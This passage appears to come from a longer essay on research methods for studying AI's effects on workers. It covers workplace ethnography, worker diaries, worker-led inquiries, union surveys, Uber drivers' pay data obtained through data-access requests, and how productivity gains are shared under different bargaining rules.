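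The researcher then codes the notes and transcripts, which means labelling each passage by topic. Passages labelled "prompting at lunch" and "working at 10 p.m." might both go under a broader theme, such as work spreading into free time. She can choose the labels in advance or develop them as she reads. Either way, she has to check whether a new theme fits the earlier material.

The researcher also checks accounts against each other. A manager may say that everybody uses the new tool, while his staff say they gave up on it in March. Interviews alone can't always settle such disagreements. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) criticises studies that rely only on questionnaires, interviews or blog posts, because they have no objective data to check people's answers against. Observation and computer logs help researchers check those answers.

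### Eight months at a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees and described their early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Ye told Counts, who writes for the university's business school, that they started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work.

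Ye was regularly on site for eight months, watching how people organised their days, attending meetings and joining everyday conversations. She also held more than 40 interviews, in which people walked her through their work, told her what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, and described how they felt at the end of the day. They worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

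Work intensified in three ways, although the company did not force anyone to use AI. People took on tasks that would once have belonged to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They worked through what used to be breaks, sending prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also did more things at once, for example reviewing code while one or more AI agents ran in the background.

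Ye thinks these changes can reinforce themselves. Suppose a claims clerk discovers that AI can help her draft letters that the legal team used to write. She enjoys being able to do it, so she starts writing them herself. After a few months, the legal team no longer plans for those letters, her manager is used to her higher output, and her colleagues feel they should match her. She begins drafting over lunch to keep up. Nobody has ordered her to do more, but she would now seem to be slacking if she went back to her old duties.

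When the employees talked about using AI, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole. This contrast was what surprised Ye most. It also suggests a weakness in short trials such as the Procter & Gamble workshop, which measured people's feelings on a single day and so could have captured the excitement but missed the strain.

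The evidence is better for the early steps of this process than for the later ones. Ye could watch people take on new tasks and work through their breaks. But when she told Counts that expectations "can gradually reset", or that constant switching can impair judgment and cause errors, she was partly explaining what might happen next. The researchers also warned of burnout but had not measured it.

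It's also unclear how much longer people worked in total. One employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said of working with AI, "You just work the same amount or even more," but those are quite different outcomes. The American time diaries suggest longer hours in exposed occupations, but they can't show what happened here because they generally record only a person's main activity at any moment. Someone who sent a prompt while eating lunch would probably report only the meal.

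The study covers one firm and has no comparison group. A growing company might have given its staff more to do even without AI. Employees seem to have already had the tools when Ye observed them, so what she knows about their work before AI probably comes mostly from their memories. No full paper seems to have appeared yet, which makes it hard for other researchers to judge how she and Ranganathan coded the material, or how many employees had a different experience.

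### Workers with less choice

Employees at a technology company have unusual freedom to decide what to work on. An earlier study, *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022), covered workers with much less freedom. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, academics and campaigners, did the research. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 78 workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States answered diary questions by text, voice or video, and 47 of them also gave interviews.

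Unlike people in the American time diaries, Bell's participants told stories about how AI had changed their jobs, close to when the events happened and without an interviewer present. Bell then used the interviews to test themes from the diaries and ask about unusual answers.

| Workers | Diaries / interviews | Some of the AI they used | What some workers liked | What some workers disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
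| Customer service agents, India | 20 / 11 | Prompts during calls, monitoring of tone, automatic call records | Less typing, with less strain on eyes and wrists | Criticism without useful advice |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 / 28 | Automatic outlines of objects in images and videos | Faster, less tedious work | Correcting wrong outlines |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 / 8 | Scanners that assign and time tasks, robots that bring items | Fewer mistakes, less walking | Repetitive movements that could cause injuries |

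In the Indian call centres, much depended on how the employer used the software. Some agents could treat its prompts as suggestions, while others had to follow them except perhaps in extreme cases. Both groups sometimes thought the software was wrong, but the agents who could ignore it felt more in control of the service they gave. Some employers used the software's assessment of calls only for coaching, and others used it to evaluate performance. All these agents would have the same exposure score, and they might give the same answer to a survey question about whether they worked with AI.

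Warehouse work can intensify without workers choosing to do more. In the American warehouses, software set targets based on past performance and company goals, timed the gaps between tasks, and notified managers if a worker fell behind for too long. Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies plan pauses, protect time for concentration and deal with AI's output in batches. That might help software engineers, who can often decide when to stop, but warehouse workers whose scanners time their pauses would need different targets before they could follow this advice.

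The workers disagreed about whether a given change was an improvement. Robots could do the fetching for workers who used to walk 10 or 20 miles a day, but some of these workers missed the exercise. A researcher who assumed from the start that less walking meant a better job would have recorded the change as purely a gain.

The study is several years old, and its participants used narrower systems than today's. Its findings about targets and discretion concern what employers did with the software, so they are probably less dated than its findings about accuracy.

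Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* summarises more recent research, including a report on how Black workers in Atlanta are training for AI. In 2026 the institute started a project to compare workers across several sectors, which could show whether changes in one workplace also occur in others. The project also aims to identify groups of workers who might organise, so its researchers will need to be especially careful to include workers who are content with AI.

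### Checking and repairing AI's work

The annotators' diaries contain some of the clearest evidence of work that AI creates. The annotators outlined objects in images and videos that other companies would use to train AI. New software could use an outline from one video frame to predict the outline in many later frames. A strong majority preferred this to drawing everything by hand, and some said they felt less tired.

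When the software got an outline wrong, workers had to wait for it to finish, then find and fix each error. Many would rather have done those tasks by hand from the start. They found correcting the software's mistakes more painstaking than doing the work themselves when they were mentally prepared for it. They were also frustrated because they had expected something called "machine learning" to be more accurate than they were.

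An employer can easily miss this work by looking only at averages. Suppose, hypothetically, that an annotator needs ten minutes to outline an object by hand. With the software, she spends three minutes waiting and checking, plus another 12 on corrections if the outline is wrong:

average time = waiting and checking time + error rate × correction time

If the software is wrong 30% of the time, tasks take 6.6 minutes on average (3 + 0.3 × 12). The company sees a saving of about a third, although three tasks in ten now take 15 minutes instead of ten. If it sets a target of seven minutes, an annotator who gets harder videos, where the software is wrong half the time, will average nine minutes and miss the target.

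The annotators Bell studied were partly protected from this. They were testing the software for the company and had no strict targets for quality or output, though they could still earn bonuses. Colleagues with deadlines probably found the errors more of a burden.

Software professionals describe similar work. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), many participants said that AI produced output quickly but that they then had to verify, debug and refine it, which sometimes took more effort than doing the task without AI. One said that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they were assigning more work with less time to do it. Ye's evidence seemed weakest for this step, and here a worker reports that it has happened. Another participant had taken over data science work after layoffs that the participant attributed to AI. A job count would include those layoffs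 but not the extra work for the people who stayed.

Some participants reported no such difficulty, and one said AI had made work much easier. Because the question was about difficult experiences, the answers are better evidence of the kinds of trouble people have than of how often they have it.

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a paper about small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, connects this to the older idea of articulation work, the coordinating and fixing that people do so that the main work can get done. AI can make a first draft easier to produce while adding to the work of checking quality and tracking where things came from. A shop owner who uses AI to write an advertisement still has to make sure the prices are right and answer to the customer if they aren't.

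The extra checking doesn't always outweigh the time saved. For *AI and the Future of Work*, a student project at Columbia University, De Leon, Griffin and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 40 people in healthcare, media, entertainment and education. Some described gains in efficiency, while others said that errors, verification and oversight had added to their work. The team also surveyed just over 80 workers, of whom 46% said that AI and automation had somewhat reduced their workload and 17% said they had significantly increased it. The sample wasn't representative, so these percentages can't be applied to workers in general, but they give us reason not to assume that everyone's experience resembles the Berkeley company's.

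### Who lets the researcher in

Readers need to know how a researcher reached the workers, because that affects who took part and what they felt able to say. Partnership on AI's *Appendix 2* compares three routes. An independent recruiter can find workers without their employer's involvement, but people may be afraid to speak without permission. An employer can give permission, but researchers have to make sure workers are free to refuse and managers don't see their answers. A union can introduce people who know a lot about how technology affects their working conditions, but active members may not be typical and their employers may already be watching them.

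The nonprofit found participants through recruiters in India and the United States and through an employer in sub-Saharan Africa. It had the employer send invitations to employees' personal email addresses, and participants took part in their own time on their own devices. The employer agreed in writing to receive only general themes. Researchers also interviewed team leaders separately, so that nobody had to criticise a boss who was present. These are good precautions, though the employer still chose which employees to invite.

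AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and the advocacy group TechEquity took a more independent approach, surveying 160 American data workers and interviewing 15 in depth.

For *Controlling Context* (2025), researchers interviewed employees of a multinational chip company about its internal AI tools. The company's risk and compliance team reviewed the interviews and approved measures to protect participants' privacy. This may have made people feel safer, but employees who thought management had made an expensive mistake might still have been guarded because they knew the company was involved.

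Workers also have reasons to hide things from their employer. De Leon and colleagues found people using restricted AI tools on their personal devices. The company's logs would not show this, and workers might not tell an interviewer they associated with management. A researcher who has spent months in the workplace is more likely to hear about it.

The choice of workplace matters as much as the choice of people. Desikan argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (2026) that the software engineers who benefit from AI tend to be senior and to work in richer countries. A study of one American firm could therefore miss the engineers whose conditions are getting worse.

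Researchers can reduce this problem by visiting more workplaces, but they then learn less about each. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use the company's model, Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits the American payroll records. That agreement is valuable because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. However, with little more than one interview per business, the researchers could seldom compare managers' accounts with those of their staff, whereas Ye spoke to roughly a fifth of one company's employees. Anthropic also sells AI, and its sample would not include businesses that had tried Claude and given it up.

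### When to stop interviewing

Qualitative researchers often stop when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. A rough calculation shows how much this can miss. If a problem affects a share p of a large workforce, and a researcher interviews n people chosen at random, then:

chance of reaching at least one affected person = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Forty interviews give about an 87% chance of hearing about a problem that affects 5% of workers. Eight interviews, the number Bell held with American warehouse workers, give only about 34%, though diaries from workers who weren't interviewed would raise that chance. These figures assume that affected workers will talk about the problem. A researcher who interviews only engineers may reach saturation quickly and still learn nothing about receptionists.

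She should also search for negative cases, people whose experience doesn't fit her explanation. At the Berkeley company, the most informative person might be someone who used AI all day and still went home early. If the worker's manager had kept her duties fixed, that would support Ye's account, because the cycle depends on rising expectations. If her duties had grown as much as everyone else's and she was still working less, the account would need revising. Readers can be more confident in a study that describes such people, as *Technostress in the Age of AI* did, than in one where everybody seems to agree.

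### Are these studies just anecdotes?

Interviews with 40 people at one company cannot show precisely how common an experience is, and on that point sceptics can fairly call them anecdotes. If eight of the 40 say they work in the evening because of AI, the true share in a large workforce could easily be anywhere from 10% to 35%, even if the researcher chose all 40 at random. In practice participants are rarely chosen at random, and they all come from workplaces where somebody agreed to let researchers in, so the uncertainty is greater still. The Berkeley study is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many workers AI has made busier.

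The objection also applies to the size of an effect and to whether AI caused it. Workers may be right that they are busier than they were two years ago, but researchers need a comparison group to show whether those workers would have been busier without AI.

But the objection is much weaker when the question is whether something happens at all, or how. Suppose the claim is that people will only work harder with AI when their managers make them. A single carefully observed company where people did so voluntarily is strong evidence against that claim. Anecdotes usually reach the public because somebody thought they were worth telling, whereas Ye watched ordinary days as well as remarkable ones. She also asked people in different departments about their work and could compare what they told her with what she had seen.

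These studies can also explain patterns in larger datasets. ActivTrak's logs showed that workers spent less time in focused work after they adopted AI, but not why. Ye's account of people running several tasks at once is a plausible explanation, and the logs make it less likely that the company she studied was unusual.

Researchers could now measure how common Ye's observations are by asking a representative sample of workers whether they sent any prompts during a break the previous day, how many tasks they had running at once, and whether their manager had raised a target since they started using AI. They might not have thought to ask about breaks if someone hadn't first spent months in an office.

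## Research led by workers and data collected by workers

In most of the studies so far, outsiders chose the questions, even when workers answered them. Some researchers and labour activists think workers should choose the questions and own the results.

Supporters of worker-led research argue partly that workers know things outside researchers may not. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, workers' accounts revealed that outsourcing firms in Kenya sought out recruits in slums, and that some migrants in Germany had employment contracts tied to their residence permits. Payroll records wouldn't show either practice, and a researcher who had never heard of these practices probably wouldn't ask about them.

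*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, also argues that outside research often treats workers unfairly. It rejects "parachute research", in which researchers enter a community, collect data for their own benefit and leave. Many data workers find interviews exploitative, and some have to relive traumatic material to take part.

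Fairness is a better reason than workers' knowledge to pay workers and let them keep what they produce. A researcher could get much of that knowledge by consulting workers before she writes her questionnaire.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Miceli and colleagues developed their method for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which people who label data or moderate content investigate their own workplaces. The method derives from Marx's questionnaire, but workers now design the research as well as supply the evidence.

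The project has four principles. Workers guide the research so that it serves their own community. The organising team treats them as experts, which includes paying them and letting them own their work. The findings should help workers organise, even if academics are less impressed. Finally, the team puts safety first, and workers decide how anonymous to be and which risks to take.

The work has four phases, which overlap in practice. The team first recruits data workers who already take part in some kind of organising, and tries to cover a range of countries and workplaces. Recruits discuss the goals, contracts and risks before they start. They are paid €35 an hour, about what a new academic researcher earns in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months, or €1,750 to €2,450 each in total.

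Next, they train in research methods, settle on a question, and interview or survey their colleagues. Each has an adviser from the team and manages a budget for paying participants, translators or illustrators. They then analyse their findings and choose how to present them. Local lawyers check every piece before publication, and the team can distort voices, blur images or change names. In the last phase, the team publishes the work in an open online collection and supports any organising that follows. Journalists can quote the published work without interviewing the workers again.

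Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries took part and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports.

Three moderators in Germany checked Facebook and Instagram posts for the outsourcing company Telus Digital. They adapted Marx's questions and used them to interview colleagues for a podcast. They had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, but decided to name both Telus and Meta, which owns the two sites. They used false names and distorted their voices to protect themselves, and they spoke German because listeners might have recognised their accents in English. They belonged to an established union, ver.di, but it gave them no legal protection, and they discussed this in the podcast.

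Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated Meta's content in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama, interviewed migrant women there about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. She turned the interviews into a zine (a small self-published magazine). Going back over these stories retraumatised her, so the team brought in a therapist for her and the other worker-researchers. When Ranta learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi, she and the team helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get new passports and fly home. An ordinary interview study would probably only have recorded the women's situation.

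Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, published an animated film under her own name. After consulting other workers in online groups, she left out the names of the platforms they worked for.

Miceli and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. They helped to structure and edit some pieces, and each change risked diluting the worker's voice. People asked what the team had contributed if the workers were the authors. One worker-researcher supported free-market policies and criticised socialism. This was awkward for a project with Marxist roots, and the team had to ask whether it had assumed that workers would share its politics.

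This last difficulty seems the most important, because it could affect the findings. Recruiting people who already organise makes sense, since they know the risks and have allies who can help them. But they have probably joined a union or campaign because something was wrong at work. The project is therefore well placed to discover abuses, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many data workers experience them.

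### A union's survey

A survey can reach workers who don't organise. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 American data workers, conducted between April and July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union produced the study with its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union is trying to organise these workers and win them better pay, so it has an interest in the answers. Its members tested the questionnaire before the partners posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks.

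The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 hours of paid work. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay for this time. More than half (53%) received nothing for taking the tests that qualify them for work, and 26% nothing for training. Waiting lowers a worker's real hourly pay:

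effective hourly pay = total pay / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker paid $15 an hour for 29 hours makes $435. If she also waits eight hours without pay, she averages $11.76 an hour. Payroll records would still show $15, because they usually include only paid hours.

The study is good evidence that unpaid waiting happens at several companies, but its percentages are less reliable. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, and nobody can weight the answers to match all American data workers, because O*NET doesn't list them separately and no public source gives their number. The text also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, and describes the 31% who reported a suspension as "nearly a quarter".

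To their credit, AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported answers that don't help a campaign. Respondents valued working from home at hours they chose, which made the job possible for some people with disabilities or young children.

### Pooling records

People can misremember how long they waited. Platforms such as Uber record waiting times automatically, but one driver's records can't show how the company treats drivers in general. Drivers can find out more by pooling their records.

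Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, describe a tool they built with a union in Colorado. An organiser there suggested measuring Uber's "take rate", the share of the fare that the company keeps. The researchers proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that passengers might complain and Uber might then remove them from the app. The researchers switched to a system in which drivers share their account records through a payroll-data company. They calculated:

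take rate = platform fees / (passenger's price − tips)

Forty-five drivers shared records of 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024, and Uber's average take rate was 30%. This is probably a little high, because the researchers dropped rides on which Uber lost money. On average, drivers estimated the current rate at 55%, when it was actually 33%.

*Our Methodology*, from Data Workers' Inquiry, treats workers as the only people who fully know their work. The Colorado drivers knew better than the researchers which method would get them into trouble, but they badly misjudged a number that was hard for them to see.

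Workers in the United Kingdom and the European Union also have a right under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has a month to respond, or up to three months in complex cases.

This right may help workers elsewhere too. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, argue that the law covers data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the worker lives. Five of the seven authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union. In four cases from Kenya and Nigeria, they used access requests to obtain documents, such as employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements, that the employers had never given the workers. A contract is better evidence of an employer's promises than anyone's memory, though it can't show whether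 the employer kept them.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used access requests on a much larger scale. It compared British drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", starting in London in February 2023. Uber had previously based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed 25% of each fare. Under the new system, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

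Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, requested the data from Uber on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per request, which the researchers had to clean, combine and strip of names. This gave them 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers looked at early graphs with the researchers and helped decide what to measure.

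One question was what counts as working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends driving to a passenger and carrying them. An employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a job with the app on, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Drivers called the graph line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

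| Working time | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives roughly the share of time that drivers spent on jobs. This share fell from 60% to 53%, so most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. A researcher who used only Uber's definition would have missed most of the fall.

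Binns and colleagues had records covering both years for 114 drivers. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average pay across the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The researchers call this a larger drop than for drivers overall, although it is smaller in the published figures. They may have adjusted only one pair of figures for inflation.

Drivers suspected that Uber was keeping more than 25% of fares, and they were partly right. Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29%. Uber kept over half the fare on some trips and lost money on others, and it tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which is true of the median but not the mean.

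The researchers also tested whether drivers could still use experience to predict their pay. A statistical model trained on 2021 trips explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average would have. For 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips explained 89% of the variation, so drivers could probably relearn the system.

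But a model trained on 2017 trips also predicted 2023 pay fairly well, at 79%, which is odd if dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless. Between February 2022 and February 2023, Uber seems to have changed what an important field in its records contained, which may explain part of the result.

The study is good evidence that most of these drivers earned less per hour, but weaker evidence about all of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. People who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. Binns and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed too. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive for the longer waits. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

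### Campaigners, risks and real participation

Campaigners can easily leave out such caveats. Worker Info Exchange International's page *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* invites drivers to join a legal claim and says the pay system has left many of them earning less. The Oxford researchers said they couldn't establish that causal claim. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, also uses the study to argue that dynamic pay pushes earnings down.

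The organisation filed its claim in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It says affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The lawsuit came after the study and doesn't make the pay records wrong, but it gives an organisation linked to the researchers' partner an interest in what those records show.

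The Colorado project shows more directly how a campaign's aims can affect evidence. Organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept at least 80%, more useful than averages. When the data didn't support their arguments, they looked for ways to produce data that matched their members' stories. Calacci and colleagues published the lower take rate anyway and reported what the organisers had done, which makes the researchers' figures more credible.

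Workers also risk retaliation. Trip records show where and when someone worked, so a company might be able to identify a driver even without a name. A court order could also force researchers to reveal who took part. Tighanimine and colleagues say that Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, faced reprisals from Sama and Meta after demanding better conditions. Fear probably keeps some of the worst-treated workers out of these studies, but contented workers have little reason to join either, and it is hard to know which absence matters more.

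Participation can also be nominal. Miceli and colleagues use the existing term "participation washing" for projects that advertise people's involvement without giving them much influence. It helps to ask what workers could decide:

| Project | What workers did | What they could decide | Who wrote the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Workers' Inquiry | Paid research | Question and format | The workers |
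| African moderators' contracts | Requested their own documents | Helped lead the project | Two academics and five union members |
| Colorado drivers | Shared ride records | Suggested the topic, rejected a method | A research team including a union organiser and an Uber driver |
| Oxford study | Shared trip records, and 15 discussed them | Helped choose what to measure | University researchers |

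By this test, a worker who fills in a union's questionnaire has little more control over the research than one who fills in an economist's. A driver who shares trip data may not want more control than that, and the data can be just as useful. But researchers shouldn't call such a study worker-led.

### Letting outsiders check

Defenders of worker-led research reply that conventional researchers also have standpoints and sponsors. Three of the four people who created the best-known exposure scores worked at OpenAI, and ADP helps fund the laboratory that analyses its payroll data. Binns and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Uber drivers whose authors included an Uber employee and had access to a random sample of the company's records. No union could get such a good sample, but Uber had an obvious interest in the results.

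This seems a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a study because a union did it, but it doesn't make the union's findings right. Outsiders need to be able to check research whoever sponsored it, and the Oxford team made that possible by posting its code and data online. Uber or anyone else can look for mistakes, including in the figures for the 114 drivers, while outsiders can't check ADP's records in the same way.

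Unions could commit in advance to what they will measure and promise to publish the results, even if the results don't help the campaign. They could also publish their questionnaires and let a researcher with no stake in the dispute repeat the analysis on a secure computer, without keeping any names. A worker who makes a comic or podcast could add a short note on how many colleagues she interviewed, how she found them and whether any disagreed with her.

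None of this would solve the problem that volunteers may differ from other workers. Researchers also need records of workers who didn't choose to take part, and companies hold those records. New York and Chicago already require ride companies to publish trip data, but the data don't show whether drivers work full-time and can't be linked to individual drivers. Uber could give an independent body the pay, waiting times and fares of a random sample of British drivers, with names removed. If hourly pay in that sample had fallen as much as it did for the 258 volunteers, it would be much harder to dismiss the Oxford result as the complaints of unhappy drivers.

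## Studies of bargaining power: who shares the gains and who decides

Uber drivers with perfect records of their pay would still need some way to change it, and so would anyone whose employer brings in AI. A tool that makes people more productive can lead to higher pay, a shorter week or a faster pace of work, depending on whether they could find another job and what rights they have in their current one.

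### Dividing a 20% gain

Suppose the insurer's 100 claims clerks each work 40 hours a week for €20 an hour and handle five claims an hour. An AI tool raises this to six, so output per hour goes up by 20%. The insurer and its clerks could divide the gain in several ways:

| Where the gain goes | Clerks | Weekly hours each | Hourly pay | Claims a week | Labour cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
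| Before the tool | 100 | 40 | €20 | 20,000 | €4.00 |
| Higher pay | 100 | 40 | €24 | 24,000 | €4.00 |
| Shorter hours, same weekly pay | 100 | 33.3 | €24 | 20,000 | €4.00 |
| Profit, through more output | 100 | 40 | €20 | 24,000 | €3.33 |
| Profit, through staff cuts | About 83 | 40 | €20 | 20,000 | €3.33 |

The job count stays at 100 whether the clerks get a 20% raise, nearly seven hours a week off, or nothing. Payroll records would show pay and hours, but not how the clerks reached six claims an hour. If the software does part of the work, they may be no more tired than before, but if managers use it to enforce a higher target, some of the gain comes from extra effort.

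Economists often model pay as a bargain over the difference between what a worker produces and what she could earn elsewhere, which they call her outside option:

pay = outside option + worker's share × (value of output − outside option)

Suppose a clerk's output is worth €26 an hour, she could earn €16 elsewhere, and her pay is that €16 plus 40% of the difference, or €20. If the tool raises the value of her output by 20%, to €31.20, her pay rises to about €22.10. But other insurers may buy the same tool and need fewer clerks. If that lowers what she could earn elsewhere to €12, her pay drops to about €19.70, even though her output is worth more than before.

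Rights at work mostly affect the worker's share of the gains. If the insurer needs consent from the worker's representatives to change the pace of work, they can ask for something in return. The time diaries fit the other half of the model, since working hours rose less where employers had to compete harder for staff.

For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025 and asked what they had done with the gains from AI. All the companies had a works council, a committee elected by employees with legal rights over matters such as dismissals, working hours and monitoring. Among companies that used AI and had seen productivity gains, 82% had put the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70% had reduced overtime, 47% had reduced work intensity and 40% had cut staff.

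Managers could report several uses of the gain, but the survey didn't measure how much went to each. A company that saved everyone an hour of overtime and dismissed a tenth of its staff would count equally under both headings. Less overtime also means less pay for people who relied on it. Works council members were slightly more likely than managers to think AI would intensify work.

### Five kinds of technology

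Employers also affect how the gains are shared when they choose which technology to buy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Expertise is well paid only if employers need it and few people have it. In the United States, air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

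The three economists distinguish five kinds of technological change:

- **Labour-augmenting:** workers do their existing tasks faster, as when an electrician replaces a hand tool with an electric cable stripper.
- **Capital-augmenting:** an existing machine gets better, such as a lighter and faster cable stripper.
- **Automation:** a machine takes over the task, such as a robot that installs cables.
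- **New task-creating:** the technology creates work that requires new expertise, as fibre-optic networks did for electricians.
- **Expertise-levelling:** less expert workers can do what only experts could do before. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can check a patient's blood oxygen, which used to require a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse.

Only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker by their definition. The first two kinds can raise or lower pay, depending on how far prices fall as output grows. Automation makes the expertise it replaces less valuable. Expertise-levelling helps newcomers but exposes experts to more competition. This may be happening in customer service, where AI assistants have helped the weakest agents most.

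Real technologies usually combine several kinds, and much of their effect depends on how employers use them. The paper's examples include Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and is meant to give them more autonomy, and Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is not very different, but say they don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

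They argue that firms automate more than is good for the economy, partly because some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose the clerk on €20 an hour could earn €16 in another job, and software could do her work as well for €18. The insurer saves €2 an hour by replacing her, but she loses €4. Together they are €2 an hour worse off, but the insurer makes the decision. Managers may also automate to weaken a union. Developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many in the field see its highest goal as artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities.

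The reasoning is good, but the evidence on AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment is pro-worker, and they rely on anecdotes for their view that most of it is not. They also expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it makes too many mistakes to work alone, an argument that gets weaker as the models improve.

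### Competition and the cost of delay

Competition is a serious economic reason to worry less about how employers and workers divide the gains. In the table, the insurer keeps what it saves when pay and hours don't change. If its rivals have the same tool, they may all cut their premiums until most of the 67 cents per claim goes to customers. Workers are customers too, and cheaper insurance also helps people who never had a job as good as the clerks'.

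New workers can also gain from a technology that harms existing ones. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing apps, which let people drive passengers without knowing the city or owning a taxi licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60%, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. A study that followed only the taxi drivers of 2000 would have found the harm to them but missed the effects on new drivers and passengers.

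Delay also costs money. If each extra claim is worth the €4 it used to cost to handle, the clerks' tool is worth €16,000 a week, and a year of negotiations before the office could use it would cost about €830,000. Workers might bear part of this cost. In the Dutch robot study, hours fell at firms that didn't buy robots when their competitors did.

This seems a strong argument against blocking useful technology, but a weaker one against bargaining over its terms. Competition may be too weak to pass the savings on to customers. Even if they do benefit, each may save a few euros while a displaced clerk loses most of a year's pay. The argument about delay also holds only if giving workers a say slows adoption, which researchers can test.

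### Call centres under different rules

Call centres suit comparisons between countries because agents do similar work with similar software. Virginia Doellgast's earlier research found that worker representatives in Germany used their legal rights and bargaining power to keep call-centre jobs skilled, while employers in the United States more often simplified the work. But German subcontractors and workplaces without collective agreements were also more likely to monitor agents closely and give them little discretion. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to national culture.

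Unions also seem to make a difference within the United States. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, combined quantitative data from a sample of 1,894 with interviews and focus groups. Where unions had an effective voice, employers monitored performance more fairly and made more use of the results to develop workers' skills, and workers were less emotionally exhausted. However, an employer that treats people well might both listen to its union and monitor fairly, in which case the union's effect would be smaller than it appears.

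AI has since changed what these unions bargain over. In *Angry callers, complex calls*, an interview by Isaacs (2026), O'Brady explains that chatbots now handle the simple questions, so agents get more of the complicated calls from angry customers. Some union contracts stop managers from using performance data to discipline agents, and one forbids keyword searches of calls. Under many contracts, people whose jobs disappear have the right to move to another position in the company. In the German and Italian cases that O'Brady's team examined, employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

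A contract can also weaken without anyone changing its wording. Unionised American employers generally need just cause to dismiss someone. A union could once defend an agent by arguing that one bad call didn't outweigh a good year. Now a manager who wants to get rid of her can search AI transcripts of all her calls for mistakes. Even the best agents make some, and O'Brady says arbitrators often don't recognise that the manager has singled her out.

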